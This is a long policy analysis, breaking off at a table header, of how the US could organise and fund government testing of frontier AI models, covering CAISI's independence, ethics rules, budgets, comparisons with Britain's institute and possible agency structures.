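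Several rules make the board's advice hard to ignore. The board can subpoena evidence, and it must publish a report on each accident it investigates. The Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation in writing and must give reasons for rejecting it. Courts cannot use the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to hide things from investigators.

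This kind of influence can be slow. The board began recommending automatic systems to stop trains in about 1970. Congress did not require them on main lines until 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and railways finished installing them in 2020.

The board is very independent on paper. It has five members with five-year terms, no more than three from one party, and at least three must have technical expertise. The statute on GovInfo allows the President to remove them only for stated causes. In May 2025 the White House nevertheless fired the vice chairman, Alvin Brown, in a short email that gave no reason. In March 2026 it fired Todd Inman, a Republican, accusing him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing at least half of the board's meetings. Inman denied all of this and called his dismissal a "political hit job", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White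 House says it fired NTSB member over misconduct* (2026).

Brown sued, but Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed his case on 31 October 2026, holding that under *Slaughter* even the NTSB's members exercise executive power, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. A higher court could disagree, but an appeal is unlikely to put him back in his seat before his term ends on 31 December 2026, the date given in Democracy Forward's *Brown v Trump amended complaint* (2025).

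If that ruling stands, very few federal bodies outside the Federal Reserve can have removal protection. In *Slaughter*, the Court did leave room to protect offices that only investigate and inform Congress. The NTSB does more than this, since it issues subpoenas and hears appeals from pilots who have lost their licences. CAISI currently has a better claim to protection, because it tests American models only with the companies' consent. If Congress gave CAISI the right to demand models, its tests would be much more reliable, but the legal case for protecting its director would be weaker.

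Congress could put a testing office in its own branch of government instead. The head of the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the President. A similar office for AI could report whatever it found. But it could not order companies to do anything, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that officials whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It would also depend on the Energy Department and the NSA for secret information, and Congress could close it by cutting off its money, as it did with its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

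### What Congress can still require

Congress can still tell an agency how to do its work, even if it can't stop the President from replacing the people who do it. The Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's power to set general procedures for agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service.

A duty to publish is probably the most useful of these procedures. CAISI has no general duty of this kind, so officials could halt its reports in June without breaking any law. The wording of a new duty would matter. Courts can order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but they rarely interfere where the statute leaves room for judgement. A researcher who wanted a summary of an evaluation would therefore have a much better case under a law that required CAISI to publish a summary of every completed evaluation within 60 days than under one that required it to "publish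 findings as appropriate".

The law could let CAISI leave attack methods and classified details out of its summaries. It could also require any official who delays a summary to tell Congress why in writing.

Congress can also arrange to hear from the experts directly. When the NTSB sends a budget request or draft testimony to the White House, it must send a copy to Congress at the same time, and no official may demand to approve it first. Congress could likewise ask for a copy of any assessment that CAISI's director sends to the National Security Council. Presidents of both parties have objected to rules like this as interference with their own staff, but under such a rule a President who wanted to change a finding would know that Congress had the original.

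Inspectors general could check whether someone had changed a finding. They work inside departments, including Commerce, but can examine records and report to Congress. They are not fully independent of the President, who can dismiss them if he gives Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. In January 2025, Trump dismissed more than a dozen without the notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate them.

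A department can also weaken an inspector general without firing anyone. In May 2025 the then Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reportedly placed one of her own advisers in the office that monitored her. The New Republic's *Tulsi Gabbard Installs Own Adviser in Agency Tasked With Watching Her* attributes the claim to two unnamed officials who spoke to the Washington Post.

The scientists themselves might report interference if they had somewhere safe to report it. The Office of Special Counsel protects federal whistleblowers from retaliation. Trump fired its head, Hampton Dellinger, in early 2025 without stating a cause, although the law required one. For *Whistleblowers shun office that's supposed to protect them*, Cohen (2025) interviewed nearly a dozen former ethics officials, lawyers and other experts. They said whistleblowers were turning to Congress, the press or inspectors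 general instead, and that some were reconsidering whether to come forward.

Expert boards offer scientists little protection either. The administration dismissed all 22 members of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, according to one of them cited in CBS News' *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing National Science Foundation*.

Congress could require each CAISI report to name the scientists who ran the tests and let them attach a written disagreement if somebody else changed their conclusions. This would protect staff less than job security would, since a manager could still remove a scientist from the next project, but the manager could not quietly change that scientist's earlier findings.

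Quorum rules and Senate confirmation give Congress some leverage over who leads an agency. CAISI's director does not need Senate confirmation, and requiring it might have made the White House more careful about choosing and removing directors in 2026. But confirmation takes time, and CAISI already lacks a permanent director. Quorum rules also carry a risk. The NTSB needs three members present to act, and *NTSB Vice Chairman Graham Retiring* (Ryan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Graham's departure would leave the board with only three members unless another joined before 2 October. With one more vacancy, the quorum rule, which is meant to protect the board's independence, would have stopped it from acting.

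### Independence from the companies

CAISI needs people who know how frontier models work, and most such people have worked for the companies that build the models. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, came from OpenAI, and Collin Burns, who was briefly its director, came from Anthropic. Former employees know where a model's weaknesses are likely to be, but they may also own shares in the company they left, have friends there, or hope to return.

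The general federal ethics rules cover most of these situations, but each has gaps.

| Situation | Rule | What the rule does not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| An official owns shares in an AI company | Working on a matter that directly affects the shares' value is a crime, except for small holdings in publicly traded companies | A superior can grant a waiver |
| An official recently worked for an AI company | For a year, the official should normally stay out of matters to which that company is a party | Writing general standards that apply to every developer |
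| An official is discussing a job with an AI company | The official must step aside from matters that affect the company | Going easy on a company in the hope of a later offer |
| An official leaves to join an AI company | The official may never represent the company before the government on a specific matter that he or she handled | Advising the company behind the scenes |

Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, about three years before he joined the government, so the one-year rule no longer applied to him. Burns became director in April 2026. If he had kept the job, he would probably have had to step aside when the government restricted Anthropic's models in June, unless an ethics official had let him take part. CAISI would then have lost its director's expertise in the most important case of the year. A deputy with no recent ties to the company could have taken over, but a small office may not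 have a suitable deputy for each of the leading developers.

Shares are easier to deal with than experience, because a researcher who joins CAISI can sell them. Federal law lets some officials postpone the tax on shares they sell to avoid a conflict of interest. This helps less if the shares are in a private company that restricts sales. Stepping aside from evaluations of that company's models may not be enough, because CAISI often compares rival models, and a tester with Anthropic shares could benefit from a bad result for OpenAI. The simplest rule would be to bar anyone who tests or ranks frontier models from owning shares in any company that develops them.

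The NTSB also hires from the industry it investigates. Brown's replacement, John DeLeeuw, was American Airlines' top safety executive. The board lets airlines and manufacturers help gather facts after a crash because they know their own equipment best, but it keeps them out of the analysis and decides the probable cause itself. CAISI could likewise let developers' engineers set up a test and correct factual errors, but not help write the conclusions.

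CAISI's reliance on companies for access to their models is probably a bigger problem than its staff's old jobs. Ethics rules apply to individuals, but the whole office suffers if a company withdraws its model, so a tester could have a reason to soften a report even without owning shares in the company. OpenAI and other companies have also lobbied the administration to preserve CAISI's power, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The companies may well believe in CAISI's work, but they may also prefer a civilian office that cannot block a release to security officials who might persuade the White House to block one.

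A statutory right of access would remove much of this pressure, since a company could not punish CAISI for a harsh report by withholding its next model. Government funding would help for the same reason. Fees from developers, as in the June draft of the Great American AI Act, are safe only if the law sets them and companies cannot threaten to stop paying.

### Who should have the last word?

The main argument for presidential control is that voters can remove a President but not a panel of experts. The Supreme Court said in *Slaughter* that people should know whom to blame when officials use power badly. Such accountability matters for decisions to restrict a frontier model because they depend on values as well as test results.

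But presidential control doesn't guarantee that anyone will know whom to blame. All the officials who dealt with Fable worked for the President, yet outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources to find out who had pressed for the order. In her *Slaughter* dissent, Justice Sotomayor argued that Congress created agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission so that people with technical knowledge would make certain decisions without regard to party, and that the ruling upsets that arrangement.

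Another argument against giving an independent commission the power to restrict models is that it might act too slowly. If someone stole a model's weights over a weekend, a five-member board might struggle to assemble a quorum in time, whereas a single official who answers to the President could act within the hour.

These arguments are all weaker when applied to testing. How often a model manages to break into a web browser doesn't depend on who is President, and a President has no legitimate use for the power to change that figure. An emergency is a good reason to act before a report is ready and to keep parts of it secret for a while, but not to keep all of it secret indefinitely.

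Congress could therefore leave the power to restrict a model with the President's appointees and focus on protecting the testers' findings. It could require the testers' written opinion within 30 days of an emergency order, classified if necessary. Any delay in publishing the unclassified part would expire unless the secretary renewed it and gave reasons. Under these rules, the government could still have restricted Fable on 12 June and kept Amazon's prompts secret, but by 12 July Congress would have known whether CAISI's testers agreed that the model was dangerous.

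## What would it take in people, money and computing?

CAISI needs enough testers to check a disputed model within 30 days, and Congress has given it about $10 million a year for all its work. Some people put its funding at $11 million or $15 million, and estimates of its British counterpart's funding range from six to ten times as much. The figures differ mostly because people count different sources of money.

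### CAISI's budget, year by year

The years in the table are federal fiscal years, which begin on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | Appropriation | Other money |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million | $10 million award from the Technology Modernization Fund, announced in July 2024 |
| 2025 | $10 million | $4.3 million transferred to NIST, probably part of the same award |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | About $5 million from the award |
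| 2027 | Unsettled; the President requested $28 million | None known |

The Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) manages, pays for technology projects across federal agencies. In *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024), GSA explained that agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that the award would pay for CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, to build the tools.

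Transformer describes the award as a loan split across two years, and adds half of it to the 2026 appropriation to get a budget of $15 million. The exact timing is unclear, because NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists $4.3 million from GSA in 2025 "for IT modernization" and nothing in 2026, and does not mention CAISI by name. CAISI may have carried money over from one year to the next. The award is temporary, and without it the $15 million budget would shrink by a third.

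The $10 million for CAISI is a maximum. Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement in 2026, including "up to $10,000,000" for CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), starts from a slightly higher figure, $11 million, perhaps because it includes some of NIST's other AI money.

The administration wants to raise that to $28 million in 2027, more than the $20 million a year in H.R. 9363. But the same budget request would cut NIST as a whole from $1.85 billion to $854 million. Much of the cut falls on one-off projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's work on measurement in biotechnology would also lose about a third of its money. CAISI would therefore grow while some of the scientists it could consult on biological risks lost funding.

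Congress has not settled CAISI's funding for fiscal 2027. In April, members of the House asked for more than the 2026 level in a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation published as *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of the Senate draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and $414 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control office, but no figure for CAISI.

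In mid-November, *Senate GOP Appropriators Would Provide $40 Million for ReConnect in 2027* (Neenan, 2026) reported that government funding would run out on 11 December and that Congress might need a stopgap funding bill. Under such a bill, agencies usually continue at the previous year's rate, so CAISI would have to wait for any increase.

### What Britain gets for its money

Britain's AI Security Institute is the closest equivalent to CAISI. The British government founded it in 2023 within its science and technology department. Like CAISI, it has no statute of its own.

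The institute receives about £66 million a year, or $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Transformer compares this with CAISI's $15 million, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. ABC News counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation and puts it at about one-eighth of the British budget. The Federation of American Scientists wrote "roughly one-tenth", apparently because it used the institute's initial £100 million, which was start-up money rather than an annual budget.

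The British institute also has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. It has more than 100 technical staff, while all of NIST's AI work, including CAISI, had 93 positions in 2026. The institute has priority access to national supercomputers, including one in Bristol with over 5,000 advanced chips.

The institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 (around $193,000), including a special allowance for scarce skills. CAISI could offer an experienced researcher slightly more, so pay does not set the institute apart. But the institute does benefit from being in London, where Google DeepMind has trained a large pool of AI researchers and salaries are generally lower than in San Francisco.

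Access to American companies' models is voluntary in both countries, and the two institutes have agreed to share research and testing. In their 2026 safety documents, the developers credited the British institute with finding several flaws but did not credit CAISI with finding any. The record was more balanced in 2025. That September, OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, which an attacker could have combined to take over a user's session. It also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports on the company's safeguards against biological misuse. CAISI has the skill to find serious flaws, so the lack of CAISI findings in the 2026 documents may be due to a shortage of staff, secrecy or the developers' choice of what to publish.

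The British institute also has better connections to its country's security agencies than CAISI does. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director. GCHQ also runs the National Cyber Security Centre, which works with the institute on hacking risks, so the institute's testers have one obvious place to go for secret information about cyberattacks. CAISI has to deal separately with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director.

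Some of this would be hard for the US to copy. A British government with a majority in Parliament can usually get the budget it wants, and it sets departments' spending for several years at a time. CAISI needs a new appropriation every year from Congress, which often misses its own deadlines. American companies may also be franker with British testers, because Britain can't do to them what the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. A pay allowance for scarce skills and direct access to the head of government don't depend on the British constitution, though Congress would have to approve the allowance.

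### Hiring people who could earn far more elsewhere

In 2026 most federal salaries are capped at about $197,000. Certain senior scientific posts can pay up to about $228,000, and most employees can receive no more than about $253,000 in total, including bonuses. Anthropic's advertisements for research engineers in 2025 typically offered more than $300,000 before shares, and some offered over $500,000. OpenAI's Sam Altman claimed that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, each equal to ten years of CAISI's appropriation.

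Federal hiring is also slow. It has taken about 100 days on average in recent years, against an official target of 80, and a Top Secret clearance has recently added around eight months. A researcher who applied in January might start in April but not have access to classified files until December. By then, a frontier AI company would have released two or three new models.

Agencies can hire faster by using direct-hire authority, which lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants, or the excepted service, which is outside the normal competitive system. The Federation of American Scientists recommends both for CAISI, along with the senior scientific posts and retention bonuses. These would bring people in faster, but a $30,000 rise would do little to close a pay gap of several hundred thousand dollars.

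Short tours of duty may help more. Michael Kratsios told a House committee in July that CAISI should recruit talented people for such tours, and that this "does require resources", according to FedScoop. A researcher who wouldn't accept half pay for a whole career might accept it for two years, especially if the job came with early access to every leading model. The Office of Personnel Management already runs one such programme, the US Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to bring in about 1,000 technologists for roughly two years each. Agencies can also borrow staff from universities and some nonprofits, which keep them on their payrolls.

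Tours of duty also have drawbacks. If a security clearance takes eight months, it uses up a third of a two-year tour unless the process starts before the person arrives. An office with 60 testers on two-year terms would have to replace 30 every year, and many testers would expect to return to the companies whose models they had tested. CAISI would need a core of permanent staff who remember how last year's tests worked and aren't looking for their next job.

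The British institute recruits well at similar salaries, so money can't be CAISI's only problem. A scientist who is already giving up a large salary will probably care a lot about director turnover and limits on publishing, and fixing those would cost nothing.

### A worked example

The right size for a testing centre depends on how many models it tests and how thoroughly. The estimate below assumes a centre that tests every major American model and a few foreign ones. The number of staff-weeks is a guess, so the total is a rough guide to scale, not a budget.

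| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | Five American developers with four major models each, plus four foreign models | 24 a year |
| Short re-tests | Two per model, after changes to the model or its safeguards | 48 a year |
| Staff time | 60 staff-weeks per full evaluation, 10 per re-test | 1,920 staff-weeks |
| People who run tests | 44 working weeks a year each | 44 people |
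| People who build new tests | One for each person who runs them | 44 people |
| Management, legal, security and support | 30 per cent of all staff | 38 people |
| Cost of staff | 126 people at $300,000 each, including benefits and office costs | $37.8 million |
| Computing | 128 chips for four weeks per full evaluation and one week per re-test, at $4 per chip-hour | $12.4 million |
| Outside experts, laboratory studies and secure rooms | Lump sum | $10 million |
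| **Total** | | **About $60 million a year** |

Sixty staff-weeks is 15 people working for four weeks. Four might test the model's hacking skills, three its skills in biology and chemistry, three its behaviour as an agent and three its safeguards, while the other two check the results and write the report. Half the technical staff build new tests because the old ones become less useful as models improve, as happened with GPQA.

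Each full evaluation would use about 86,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $344,000 in computing. The centre would keep about 350 chips running all year, which is within the range of 128 to 512 that the Federation of American Scientists cites for a testing cluster. The bill would be lower if developers let CAISI use their computers for free.

The total depends most on staff time. Halving the staff-weeks lowers the budget to about $41 million, and doubling them raises it to about $98 million. The federation's own estimate for CAISI+ is $67 million to $155 million a year with 80 to 150 technical staff, but that includes its research and emergency teams.

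If costs were proportional to the number of evaluations, $10 million would pay for four full evaluations a year, $20 million for eight and the President's $28 million for eleven. Most of the forty or more evaluations that CAISI had reportedly completed by June 2026 must therefore have been much narrower than those in this example. Narrower evaluations are a sensible way to use a small budget, but a hurried test can easily miss a skill that takes days to draw out of a model.

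Charlie Bullock, a senior research fellow at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that $20 million would let CAISI do its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". Representative Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need $100 million, which would pay for the whole programme in the example and leave $40 million. Keeping three experts on duty around the clock for emergencies would take about 15 more people and $4.5 million.

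The rest could go towards a building. The federation estimates that setting up CAISI+ would cost $155 million to $275 million, including a secure facility for model weights, or $31 million to $55 million a year if spread over five years. A centre with $20 million could not afford this and would have to keep testing the most sensitive models on someone else's computers.

### Should the companies pay?

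Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review their new medicines since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In exchange, the FDA agreed to meet deadlines, and it used the money to hire hundreds of reviewers. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million.

The Government Accountability Office found in 2002 that the median time to approve a standard new drug had fallen from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes at the FDA, but the agency probably could not have cleared its backlog without the extra staff.

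The deadlines may have made drug approvals less safe. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Companies later had to withdraw the drugs approved just before a deadline several times as often for safety reasons. The FDA disputed some of the data, and withdrawals are so rare that the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, someone testing an AI model under a 30-day limit who had an unexplained result on day 29 would face the same temptation as an FDA reviewer to finish on time instead of investigating further.

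The FDA has also come to depend on the fees, which now pay for roughly two-thirds of its work on new drugs. The law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and the agency negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend the fees on watching for problems in drugs already on sale. An AI law that allowed fees only for pre-release evaluation would repeat this mistake, leaving no fee money for handling incidents such as the intrusion at Hugging Face.

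Fees would be harder to use for AI than for drugs, for two reasons. A drug company pays because it can't sell a medicine without approval, but an AI developer can currently refuse a test. Charging for each evaluation would give it another reason to refuse. The FDA also collects fees from hundreds of companies. If five AI developers shared a $60 million budget equally, each would pay $12 million, and losing one would cut the centre's income by a fifth.

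An annual levy on every developer above a certain size would avoid the first problem, because a company would owe the same amount whether or not CAISI tested its models. The fees in the June draft of the Great American AI Act were close to such a levy. The largest developers could easily afford it, since $12 million is less than 0.5% of what a company must spend on AI each year, on average, to reach the top tier of the FRONTIER Act.

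Donations are a weaker substitute for money from Congress. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a NIST Foundation could raise funds if Congress provides too little, but the most likely donors include AI companies and their shareholders, who could stop giving after an unfavourable report. Other federal agencies could pay CAISI to evaluate models they plan to buy. This would create fewer conflicts of interest, but testers would spend more of their time on questions such as whether a chatbot handles tax forms correctly.

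Ordinary appropriations are the simplest choice, since $60 million is about a seventh of what the Senate's draft would give the Bureau of Industry and Security. The federation recommends a multi-year appropriation with its own budget line, which would let CAISI offer a researcher a two-year job with the second year already funded. If Congress adds a levy, it could copy a safeguard in the drug law, which lets the FDA collect fees only while Congress keeps its own contribution above a set minimum.

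## One agency, a lead agency or several: how would each handle the same model?

A testing centre with $60 million a year would still need someone to make decisions based on its results. Several agencies share that job today, and Executive Order 14409 has no rule for settling disagreements among them over what to do with a dangerous model. According to Asia Society, no agency is clearly responsible for deciding when a model's capabilities should trigger a review before release.

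The government could organise the work in three basic ways:

- **White House coordination.** Agencies keep their own powers, and a White House office tries to get them to agree. This is roughly the present arrangement.
- **A lead agency.** A statute gives one agency the duty to run the process and reach a decision by a deadline. Other agencies keep their powers and experts, and the lead agency has to hear them.
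- **A single agency.** Congress moves the main powers over frontier models into one body, which tests them, sets standards, restricts releases and responds to incidents.

Most current proposals don't fit neatly into one of these arrangements. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department many of the powers of a single agency but leave the NSA and CISA where they are. Anthropic has proposed testing modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, according to Khan (2026), whose work for the Institute for Security and Technology covers developers' proposals. A single agency could run such a system most easily, but a lead agency could also do it.

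### What happens when agencies share a field

Federal agencies commonly share authority. The average law gives authority to almost three executive agencies, according to a count by Farhang and Yaver cited in *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip*. Freeman and Rossi (2012) explain in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* that this happens because each congressional committee wants the agencies it oversees to get a share of any new power, and because legislators who can't agree on one agency may compromise by choosing two. Some overlaps also build up by accident as Congress adds new laws to old ones.

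Two agencies may end up doing the same work. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission both enforce competition law, for example, and have sometimes disagreed about how to do it. CAISI and the NSA both test models for hacking skills. When skilled testers are scarce, duplication keeps some of them from other work, but one agency may also catch what the other misses. Freeman and Rossi give the example of an offshore oil rig, where a Coast Guard inspection may still find the fault if the agency in charge of drilling neglects its safety rules.

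Dividing a field among specialist agencies can leave gaps between them. In food safety, the Food and Drug Administration covers most products and the Agriculture Department covers meat and poultry, while more than a dozen other agencies have smaller roles. Congress's auditors concluded in 2008 that this division had led to inconsistent oversight and poor coordination. Biological risk from frontier AI falls into a similar gap.

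Spreading power across several agencies should make capture harder, because lobbyists have to persuade more people. Capture means that an industry wins over its regulator, which then serves the companies instead of the public. But if every agency has a veto, a company needs to win over only one of them to block a decision. Companies can also look for the most sympathetic official, as large banks reportedly did around the 2008 financial crisis when they appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve against a tougher regulator. An AI developer that disliked the NSA's findings could take its case to Commerce, which promotes American AI abroad.

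A single agency would end this shopping around, but developers would then have only one agency to influence. Khan warns that a body that keeps updating its own standards is always open to influence from whoever has the most technical knowledge. In frontier AI, that is usually the developers.

A merger may also just move disagreements inside the new agency, where outsiders can't see them. Freeman and Rossi therefore generally prefer separate agencies with stronger duties to coordinate. ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, based a formal recommendation on their study. The duties they describe range from weak to strong:

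1. An agency may consult others.
2. It must consult them.
3. It must publish their comments and its reply. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to do this when the Agriculture Secretary comments on its pesticide rules within 30 days.
4. It must follow their recommendations unless these conflict with its legal duties, and publish findings if it refuses. This applies to wildlife agencies' advice on licences for hydropower dams.
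5. It must get their agreement, which gives each of them a veto.

Under a rule like the one for dams, the NSA's recommendation on a hacking risk would stand unless Commerce rejected it with written findings, part of which Commerce might have to keep secret. The NSA would have real influence but couldn't block a decision indefinitely.

Shah (2018) argues in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that such statutes can blur who is accountable and make agencies harder for the President to control. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can dismiss almost any agency head, so control is less of a worry than it was when she wrote. Blurred accountability is still a risk, and a statute could reduce it by naming the one official who must sign the decision.

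Biber (2012), replying to Freeman and Rossi, thinks the choice between lumping decisions together and splitting them up will never go away. *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation* (Camacho and Glicksman, 2020) usefully separates two parts of that choice. Agencies can have overlapping or distinct jobs, and in either case they can work together or alone. The EPA and the federal road safety agency had overlapping jobs but worked closely when they wrote joint rules on vehicle emissions and fuel economy. They formed joint technical teams, pooled their data and examined each other's computer models, but each kept its own model. CAISI and the NSA could test AI models' hacking skills in the same way.

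### What earlier reorganisations show

The largest recent merger of federal agencies created the Department of Homeland Security. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, more than forty agencies did some homeland security work. In 2002 Congress moved all or part of 22 agencies, with about 170,000 staff, into the new department. Freeman and Rossi doubt that this would have been politically possible without a national emergency, and call it highly debatable whether the merger made the government more effective.

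Some of the old disputes survived the merger. Auditors found that drug investigators in different agencies could still duplicate each other's work and even put officers in danger. The Federal Emergency Management Agency lost its independence in the merger, and its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was widely criticised. Poor leadership was also to blame, but the next year Congress restored some of the agency's autonomy. Congress did not merge its own committees, and in 2004 the commission on the 2001 attacks counted 88 committees and subcommittees that the department's leaders had to answer to.

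The merger also left out the FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information before the attacks was one of the main reasons for reform. Congress dealt with them separately in 2004 by creating the Director of National Intelligence. The director sets priorities for the intelligence agencies and prepares their joint budget, but does not command them. Most of the money and staff stayed in the Defense Department, and Freeman and Rossi note that the director still had to coordinate with the intelligence units there.

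This partial control worked for some purposes, such as giving analysts from different agencies a shared centre for studying terrorism. But in 2009 the director, Dennis Blair, tried to choose the senior American intelligence representative in some foreign countries, a job that normally went to the CIA's local chief. The CIA objected, and the White House took its side. That December a man about whom different agencies already held several warning signs tried to blow up an airliner over Detroit.

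The Super Intelligence Force has a similar problem and has even less formal authority. Its members can call a meeting about a model, but Commerce would still sign an export order and the NSA would still hold its own test results.

Naming a lead agency doesn't solve the problem by itself, as the federal government found with power lines. A long line across federal land may need permits from several agencies. In 2005 Congress told the Energy Department to coordinate them, and nine agencies signed an agreement the following year. The agreement had little effect, and companies still had to go from one agency to the next. When the agencies tried again in 2009, the departments that managed the land took the lead, all the agencies worked from a single set of documents, and they agreed on clear timelines. Freeman and Rossi present the new process as an improvement, though they were writing only about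 two years later. Like most agreements between agencies, the 2009 agreement generally couldn't be enforced in court.

### The Committee on Foreign Investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is probably the closest precedent for a lead agency on frontier AI. It examines foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. President Ford created it by executive order in 1975. Congress scrutinised it intensely in 2006 over a Dubai company's plan to take over operations at six American ports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020). Congress wrote the committee into law the next year.

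The Treasury Secretary chairs the committee. The other regular members are the heads of the State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the US Trade Representative and the head of the President's science office. The Director of National Intelligence and the Labor Secretary take part without a vote.

Treasury also chooses another department to help run each case. It might choose the Defense Department for the purchase of a company that makes missile parts. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 4565. Authority to review certain mergers, acquisitions, and takeovers*, the chosen department can recommend a full investigation. Only its head or deputy head can ask for more time, so a senior official has to take responsibility for a delay.

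The process has four possible stages:

| Stage | Limit |
|---|---|
| Review | 45 days |
| Investigation, if needed | 45 more days |
| Extension, in extraordinary circumstances | 15 more days |
| President's decision, if the committee refers the case | 15 more days |

Companies normally have three business days to answer the committee's questions, according to its website. The committee can agree on conditions with them, such as keeping sensitive data away from the foreign owner. If conditions would not be enough, it can refer the case to the President, who may prohibit the purchase or order the buyer to sell.

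The committee must by law keep companies' information confidential, including the fact that they have filed, but the President must announce a decision publicly. Courts mostly cannot review that decision, although an appeals court ruled in 2014 that a company has a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond.

Most filings are voluntary, but filing protects companies because the committee normally can't reopen a case once it has cleared a purchase. If a company doesn't file, the government may examine the purchase later and undo it. The AI framework under Executive Order 14409 offers no such protection. Copying this protection for AI would be risky, because somebody may find a new way round a model's safeguards soon after the government clears the model. A narrower version could protect a developer from a second review only until new evidence appeared or the model changed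 substantially.

Very few CFIUS cases reach the President, probably because companies and agencies would both rather settle than lose control of the outcome. Steptoe's *Insights from the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* counts 207 full notices in 2025, of which 114 went to investigation, eight got an extension and two ended in presidential decisions.

The deadlines can slip. If time is running out, a company can withdraw its notice and file again, which restarts the clock. According to Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026), this happened with 25 per cent of notices in 2025, up from 18 per cent in 2023. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*, companies should expect a notice to add three and a half to five months to a purchase, including preparation. Government shutdowns also stop the clock, and CFIUS reports that they did so for more than 120 days in total in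 2025. A frontier developer might release a new model in that time.

The committee also needed more technical knowledge than its members could supply, so in 2025 Treasury set up an office of scientists, engineers and data specialists to examine investments. A lead agency for AI would need its own experts from the start, or it would have to defer to whichever department was most confident.

Agencies that send a dispute to the President will get a decision, but not necessarily one made on technical grounds. In December 2024 the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could not agree on whether to let Nippon Steel of Japan buy U.S. Steel, so it referred the case to President Biden. He had already opposed the purchase in public, and he blocked it in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review and approved a revised deal in June.

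### One invented model, handled three ways

Suppose a developer gives the government 30 days' notice of a new model. With its safeguards off, the model breaks into a mock water company's network in six of 20 attempts (assumed). No earlier model could break in. The NSA wants to keep the model from the public for 90 days (assumed). CAISI thinks the developer's safeguards are good enough if only approved organisations can use the model's hacking capabilities. Treasury wants banks to have it immediately.

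To keep the comparison fair, each structure gives one official the same legal power to restrict a model for up to 45 days, as with a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act. That official is the Commerce Secretary in the White House coordination and lead-agency versions, and the agency's head in the single-agency version. In all three, the assumed outcome is the same compromise, in which the model is released publicly but only approved organisations can use its hacking skills.

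A handoff occurs when a file moves to people who must read it before work can continue. Every number in this table is assumed.

| Event | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Developer gives notice and full access | Day 0 |
| Planned public release | Day 30 |
| Testing of hacking skills | 14 days |
| Handoff between agencies | 2 days |
| Handoff within an agency | 1 day |
| Other agencies' time to comment | 5 days |
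| Settling a dispute, if one official has a duty to decide | 3 days |
| Settling a dispute, if nobody has that duty | 10 days |
| Attack using the model | Day 40 |

**White House coordination.** The developer notifies the National Cyber Director's office, which passes the model to CAISI and the NSA. They test it separately until day 16, and their reports reach the White House on day 18. The office asks the other agencies for comments and receives them by day 27. Officials then take an assumed ten days to settle the dispute. The White House sends the result to the Commerce Secretary, who signs an order on day 39.

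That is nine days after the planned release. The developer could lawfully have released the model on day 30 without the restriction, because nobody had ordered it to wait. If officials had asked it to wait, it would probably have agreed, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. But then the developer would have had no order to challenge during the delay, and officials would have had no duty to publish their reasons for it.

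Under **a lead agency**, the developer notifies Commerce. CAISI and the NSA test the model over the same 14 days (assumed) and compare results as they go. Commerce has their reports on day 18 and the other agencies' written objections on day 27. The statute gives the secretary three days (assumed) to decide, so the order takes effect on day 30. The head of a department that still disagrees can appeal to the President. If the appeal takes two days to reach him (assumed) and he has 15 days to answer, as in foreign investment cases, he must decide by day 47. The secretary's order applies in the meantime.

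**A single agency.** Congress has moved CAISI, the NSA's model testers and Commerce's power over models into one agency. Its testers start testing the model on day 1 and report to the agency's head on day 16. Two divisions disagree, and the head decides on day 19.

| Result | White House coordination | Lead agency | Single agency |
|---|---|---|---|
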